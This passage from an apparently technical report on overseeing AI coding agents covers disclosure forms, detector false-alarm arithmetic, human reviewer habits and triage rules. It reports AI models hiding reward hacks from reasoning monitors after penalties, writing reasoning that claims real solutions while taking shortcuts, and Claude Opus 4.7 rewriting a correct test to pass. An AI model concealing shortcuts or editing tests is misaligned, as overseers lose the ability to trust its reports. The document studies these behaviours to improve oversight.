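An overseer may be tempted to mark an agent down for an admission in its report. Google observed the effects of similar pressure by accident, in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The run penalised reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

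The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

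In a comparable run scored without access to the reasoning, the number of mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the silence.

A short calculation shows how misleading the fall in mentions was. Suppose there were 100 hacks in a given amount of work at the start, and that the 26% was growth in their number. About 11 of the 100 were silent and 89 were open. By the end there were 126 hacks, of which 46 were silent and 80 open. Open hacks fell by only a tenth, while silent ones quadrupled. Anyone who counted hacking words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. The calculation is rough because the 26% refers to features associated with hacking, not confirmed hacks.

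A similar effect seems likely wherever the penalty depends on what the agent admits, although telling a user about a trade-off between security and speed differs from revealing in written reasoning that it cheated on a task. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, since training reinforces whatever avoids the penalty. A team could produce a milder version of this effect without training, by editing its instruction file until the warnings stop or by choosing the agent whose pull requests contain the fewest warnings.

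Some simple arithmetic shows how to avoid this. Let *c* be the penalty for a disclosed loss, *f* the extra penalty for an undisclosed one, and *p* the chance that the overseer finds an undisclosed loss. Staying silent costs *p*(*c* + *f*) on average. Disclosure is the cheaper choice if *c* < *p*(*c* + *f*), which means

*f* > *c*(1 − *p*) / *p*

The extra penalty has to be larger than *c* if the overseer finds half of the undisclosed losses, and larger than 9*c* if the overseer finds only one in ten. A penalty that large would probably encourage agents to list every conceivable drawback, which would make the serious ones hard to spot.

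Keeping *c* small is safer. The shop can refuse option A and ask for option D without scoring the agent lower for explaining the problem. Penalties should be based on the measured loss, and an admission should never increase them.

Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its original behaviour, also led to a model that took shortcuts while its reasoning described actually solving the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. An admission of a trade-off in an agent's reasoning is a useful lead, but the lack of one is poor evidence that no quality attribute suffered.

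### Asking for a record of each decision

A project can also ask for disclosures directly, in a fixed format. Software architects already use one, the architecture decision record, which is a short document that explains a single design decision. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) traces its history. Tyree and Akerman proposed a structured template for recording a decision's reasons, assumptions and consequences. Nygard later introduced a lighter version, a brief text file that developers store and track with the code. It became popular because it takes little effort, but it is less suited to complicated decisions.

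A disclosure form for one agent's change can be shorter still. Here is one with four fields, completed for option A:

| Field | Entry for option A | How the overseer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Store each permission result for 60 minutes | Find the setting in the code |
| Alternatives | Add an index and keep checking on every visit; not tried | Have an agent build it, then run the timer |
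| Attribute weakened | Security: a blocked account can keep reading its orders for up to an hour | Compare it with the list of measured losses |
| Evidence | Average load time fell from 900 to 223 milliseconds; a test account could still see its orders 59 minutes after the block | Repeat both measurements |

The agent should complete the "attribute weakened" field separately for security, privacy and maintainability, even if the entry is "none found", and state what it checked. An agent that omits a loss must then either leave a visible blank or make a false claim that the overseer can test. Completing the field may also prompt the agent to look for a loss it would otherwise have missed, as some models in Sun's study did when asked to review their own code. Nobody has tested whether this form has the same effect.

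Agents already write many of these records. In July 2026, van Heesch and colleagues held a discussion with 22 practitioners and researchers. Several said that writing decision records was one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI in their work. The participants still wanted people to judge the reasons behind each decision. This is wise because an agent can write a plausible reason after the fact or list alternatives it never considered.

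Some participants also used the records as a memory for agents, which otherwise start each session with no information about earlier decisions. This makes an inaccurate record more harmful, because later agents may rely on it. If one agent wrongly writes that all database access goes through the data-access layer, the next may update only that layer when it changes the database.

#### Do written records match the code?

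The best available test covers similar statements in the instruction files that projects write for agents. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are and estimated that only 2.2% were actually wrong. When moving code made a statement out of date, developers corrected it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit. The import rules were much less reliable. The code violated 18% of them from the start, and nearly all of those stayed violated.

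The difference probably arises because a statement about a folder describes what is there, while a rule often describes what the team would like to be true. Many entries in a disclosure form resemble rules. For example, the claim "Only the order-history page uses this cache" covers the whole codebase, including parts the agent may not have read.

Language models can help with the checking. Ghimire and Damian cite a study by Su and colleagues in which models detected violations of decision records well when the decision was visible in the code. A 60-minute lifetime is visible as a number in a settings file, but the overseer has to run a test to find out whether a blocked account loses access, because that depends on how the login, the cache and the blocking function work together.

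When a record and the code disagree, someone can remove the disagreement by editing the record. According to an industrial study that Ghimire and Damian cite, fewer than half of detected architecture violations were gone four months later, and architects often changed the architecture's description instead of the code. An agent could do the same, much as Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a correct test when it couldn't edit a faulty permission check. An edit to an existing record therefore needs its own justification.

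The most durable part of a record is evidence that a program can recheck. If the shop accepts a five-minute cache, it can keep the test that blocks an account, waits five minutes and reloads the page. The test will fail if a later agent raises the cache lifetime to a day, whether or not anyone has read the record since.

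## Deciding what a human reviewer should see

A project that runs attack tests, privacy comparisons, dependency rules and checks on agents' reports will collect many warnings. Somebody has to use them to decide whether to accept, question or reject each change. People can't investigate every warning closely, so the project also has to choose which ones a reviewer sees.

### Why most warnings can be false

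Suppose agents deliver 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain a silent loss. A detector that catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 raises 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones. A reviewer who opens all 65 warnings finds a real loss in about one in four.

The reason is the low base rate, which is the share of changes that have a loss to begin with. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of losses caught and *f* the share of sound changes wrongly flagged, the share of warnings that are real is

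*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*) = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049) = 25%

If half of the changes had a loss, 94% of the same detector's warnings would be real. Results from a benchmark full of flawed changes are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a project will get.

The base rate also varies within a project. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 changes touch sensitive areas such as logins or personal data, and these contain 12 of the 20 losses. About 10 of the detector's 14 alarms on these changes would be true, compared with about 6 of 51 on the other 900. Reviewers with limited time should therefore start with the sensitive changes.

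### Combining two detectors

A second detector with the same error rates can reduce false alarms or catch more losses, depending on the rule for combining the two.

| A person sees the change if | Losses caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single detector flags it | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Both detectors flag it | 13 | 2 | 84% |
| Either detector flags it | 19 | 96 | 17% |

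The second row comes from multiplying the rates: 20 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8 and 980 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5. In the third row, a loss is missed only if both detectors miss it, so together they catch 20 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 19.2 losses and raise 980 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) = 95.6 false alarms.

These calculations assume that the detectors err independently. Among changes with a loss, and separately among changes without one, a flag from one detector must not make a flag from the other more likely. Two language models that process the same code may well violate this assumption, because they were trained on similar data and the same misleading comment can cause both to err.

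*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this problem with nine models that labelled 1,000 items of text. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. A formula that *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) also uses converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

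*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

If the errors of the two invented detectors had the same correlation, the chance that both wrongly flag a sound change would be *f*² + φ*f*(1 − *f*), or 2.1%. Requiring both detectors to flag a change would then give 21 false alarms instead of 2. Labelling text differs from reviewing code, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Evidence from code review is similar. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave AI reviewers 1,000 past pull requests that each contained a known bug. Combining three reviews by the same model raised the share of bugs found by only 2 to 5 percentage points and cost about 3.5 times as much as one review. Using three different models was slightly worse.

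A model is better paired with a check that uses another kind of evidence. If a model flags option A, the shop can block an account and reload the page, and one failed test confirms the problem. It makes sense to let either detector flag a possible loss and then have a program try to confirm it before a person sees it. Losses that are hard to test, such as option C's, still need a person's judgment.

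### How people review agents' work

Sending a warning to a person helps only if that person examines the change properly. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits for agents in advance, planned the work with them and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched agents work. They also used four shortcuts when reviewing, each of which could hide a silent trade-off:

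- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. A plan to "cache permission results" may not mention how long the results last.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Options A to D all pass.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. Option B looks like ordinary caching.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier.

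One developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more if they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Other developers were stricter, including one who read every line. There were too few interviews to show how common each habit is, and the tasks were mostly small.

Reviewers may also know less about code that an agent wrote for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small browser game. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their code.

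| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in your code? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| Which of these functions and other elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent users had built a more accurate game but understood less of it. When both groups then had to extend their games without the agent, they did about equally well. The last question in the table is closest to a reviewer's job. The groups barely differed on it, although the researchers suspect the question was too easy.

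The seven agent users who accepted edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through automatically. But these groups are small, and the file-by-file group also knew more to begin with. The study used students and an old model, GPT-4.1, so it is better evidence that the risk exists than of how large it is in professional work.

Reviewers' attention may also decline with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on the code fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval rates for human pull requests fell in the same projects. Some of the extra approvals may be justified, since reviewers can learn which changes are safe. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated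 AI Research* (2026) found a broader decline in human comments in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the rest.

People say they are stricter than this. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026), 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, and 19.4% said the same of a human-written one. However, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 59% of the agents' pull requests that received any review had reviews only from other agents, although people may have looked without commenting.

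### What human and AI reviewers catch

Human reviewers score 50% by design in Yang's benchmark, because they caught half of its bugs before the project accepted the change and people found the other half later. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs with its five highest-ranked comments, and it and the human reviewers together caught 82.1%. The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the edited lines. Detection also fell by up to 25.5% on private code from two large codebases at one company, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

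People were relatively better at catching maintainability problems, which is a reason to send a change like option C to a person. The AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. The benchmark doesn't show how many of the AI reviewers' other comments were false alarms, and Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review.

Code comments and pull request descriptions can also mislead AI reviewers. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both presented it as correct. This is another reason to withhold the description until the AI reviewer has finished.

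In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked newer models to accept or reject 90 patches that had passed their original tests. At high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. The true miss rate may be lower, because 32 of the "wrong" patches failed a test that may be stricter than the request. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a review tool.

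Shen and colleagues told their reviewer to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect, and to treat remarks about security and performance as feedback. A reviewer with those instructions could notice option A's hour of leftover access and still pass the patch. An overseer looking for silent trade-offs should treat a loss beyond what the project tolerates as a reason to fail the patch.

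Human reviewers have biases too. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 students and 14 professionals chose between security patches. Some abandoned their first choice when they learned that a language model had written it, regardless of its technical merit. But Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling code as written by a language model had no clear effect, while more complex code led people to accept more wrong revisions. In real pull requests about security, Rabbi and colleagues found that reviewers often missed recurring weaknesses but rejected other changes over minor issues. It therefore makes sense to keep changes small and show reviewers the measured loss in quality before they see who wrote the code.

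### Triage rules

Some companies already sort changes by risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that combines fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer. One type of automated change qualifies for approval without a person only if its record over the past 60 days includes few reversals and few human rejections. *Pomona* (2026) describes a program at Bloomberg that rejects an agent's pull requests if they exceed 100 lines. A person reviews the rest. The team added the program after finding that the agent sometimes ignored a written size limit.

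The rules below are a proposal for silent trade-offs. Four kinds of decision always go to a person, even if no detector objects:

| Decision | What triggers the rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and permissions | New access, or a check that is missing or runs less often | Whoever is responsible for security |
| Personal data | A new destination, longer retention or a wider audience | Whoever is responsible for privacy |
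| New dependency | A new package or source in the full package list | A maintainer |
| Irreversible migration | A change to stored data that the project can't undo | Whoever is responsible for the data |

The triggers should depend on what the change does as well as on which files it edits. Option A edits the order-history page, not the login code, so a rule based on file names could miss it.

Some evidence supports showing reviewers authentication decisions first. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports on a test by DryRun, a company that sells security reviews. Three agents each built a game, and the task that added player logins and saved games was the riskiest for all of them. Most of the serious flaws in the finished games came from design choices in that task.

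For all other changes, the measured losses determine the decision:

- **Accept** if every required check ran and no loss exceeds its tolerance.
- **Question** if a warning is unconfirmed, the agent's explanation is vague, or nobody knows whether another option would avoid the loss.
- **Reject** if a loss exceeds its tolerance and a known option avoids it.

A person may accept a loss beyond the tolerance if it is forced or temporary and its size is known. The person who accepts it should be responsible for the attribute that gets worse. Someone who asked for a faster page shouldn't be able to give up customers' privacy on their own, and nobody on the project can waive a legal duty.

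When a reviewer accepts a trade-off, the record should state what was lost, why that was acceptable, who accepted it and when the acceptance expires. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a company where agents acted through people's accounts, so an approval from one of those accounts is weak evidence that a person made the decision. Approvals should therefore come from an account that no agent can use.

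### The order-history page from request to verdict

The shop has already written down its limits. A blocked account must lose access within five minutes, each service may read only the customer data it needs, all database access goes through one module, and saving an order may take at most five milliseconds longer. The shop then gets a request to bring the order-history page under 300 milliseconds, and four attempts produce options A to D.

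All four options pass the functional tests and the timing check. The shop then compares each one with the old page before anyone reads the agent's description.

| Option | What the checks find | Who sees it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A blocked account keeps its access for up to 60 minutes | Security lead | Reject |
| B | More services can read addresses, and copies remain for up to 24 hours after an account closes | Privacy lead | Reject |
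| C | The page imports the database library directly | Maintainer | Question |
| D | Saving an order takes two milliseconds longer | Nobody has to | Accept |

For option A, the security lead sees the failed test, the 60-minute setting, the five-minute limit and the measurements for option D. The loss was silent because the agent wrote only "Permission results are now cached". The measurements for option D show that the loss was also avoidable. The lead rejects the change but does not penalize the agent for anything it disclosed.

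The privacy lead asks why other services need customers' addresses. The request gives no reason, and the page doesn't display the addresses, so option B fails too.

The maintainer asks whether option C's query can move into the data-access layer. If the agent moves it and the page stays under 300 milliseconds, the shop can accept the revised version after running every check again. In Sagenschneider's experiment, adding an AI reviewer that commented on structure usually lowered the share of versions that passed every test, even though agents implemented each new rule correctly over 99% of the time.

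Option D adds an index, which is a database migration, but the shop can remove the index without losing data, so the rule on irreversible migrations doesn't apply. The index makes saving slower, but still within the limit.

Now suppose that a sale starts tonight and the shop can't build the index until Monday. The security lead could accept a shorter version of option A for the weekend:

| Field | Entry |
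|---|---|
| Loss | A blocked account can keep its access for 15 minutes; the limit is 5 |
| Reason | The page averages 282 milliseconds if customers load it every two minutes; the index isn't ready |
| Accepted by | The security lead, through an account that no agent can use |
| Expires | Monday, when option D replaces it |
| Continuing check | Block an account, wait 15 minutes and confirm that the page refuses access |

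### Whether the checking costs more than it saves

Coding agents save less time if people spend longer on reviews. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

Automated review is fairly cheap by comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.12 per review at high effort in Shen's experiment, and Claude Opus 5 cost $2.97 in Yang's, which used larger changes. Suppose the invented detector also costs $2.97 per change, and a human review takes 15 minutes at $100 an hour. People review all 100 sensitive changes and the 51 warnings among the other 900:

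1,000 × $2.97 + 151 × $25 = $6,745

The cheaper process costs about $6.75 per change, or four minutes of a reviewer's time. Having a person spend 15 minutes on every change would cost $25,000 in total. If the cheaper process finds 16 of the 20 losses, each one costs about $420 to find. That is worth paying to prevent access to a stolen account, but not to catch a slightly awkward function.

The calculation excludes the work of writing down goals and building tests, which could cost a small project more than the reviews. Raising the AI's effort level also has diminishing returns. In Shen's experiment, moving Claude Opus 5.5 from low to medium effort cost $0.41 for each additional wrong patch it caught, while moving from medium to high cost $2.30.

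The objection is right for some work, such as prototypes. One developer in Dhanorkar's study let agents "run wild" on them because the design didn't matter. The shop can skip most of these checks for a demo with invented customers, but it should run them before the same code handles real orders.
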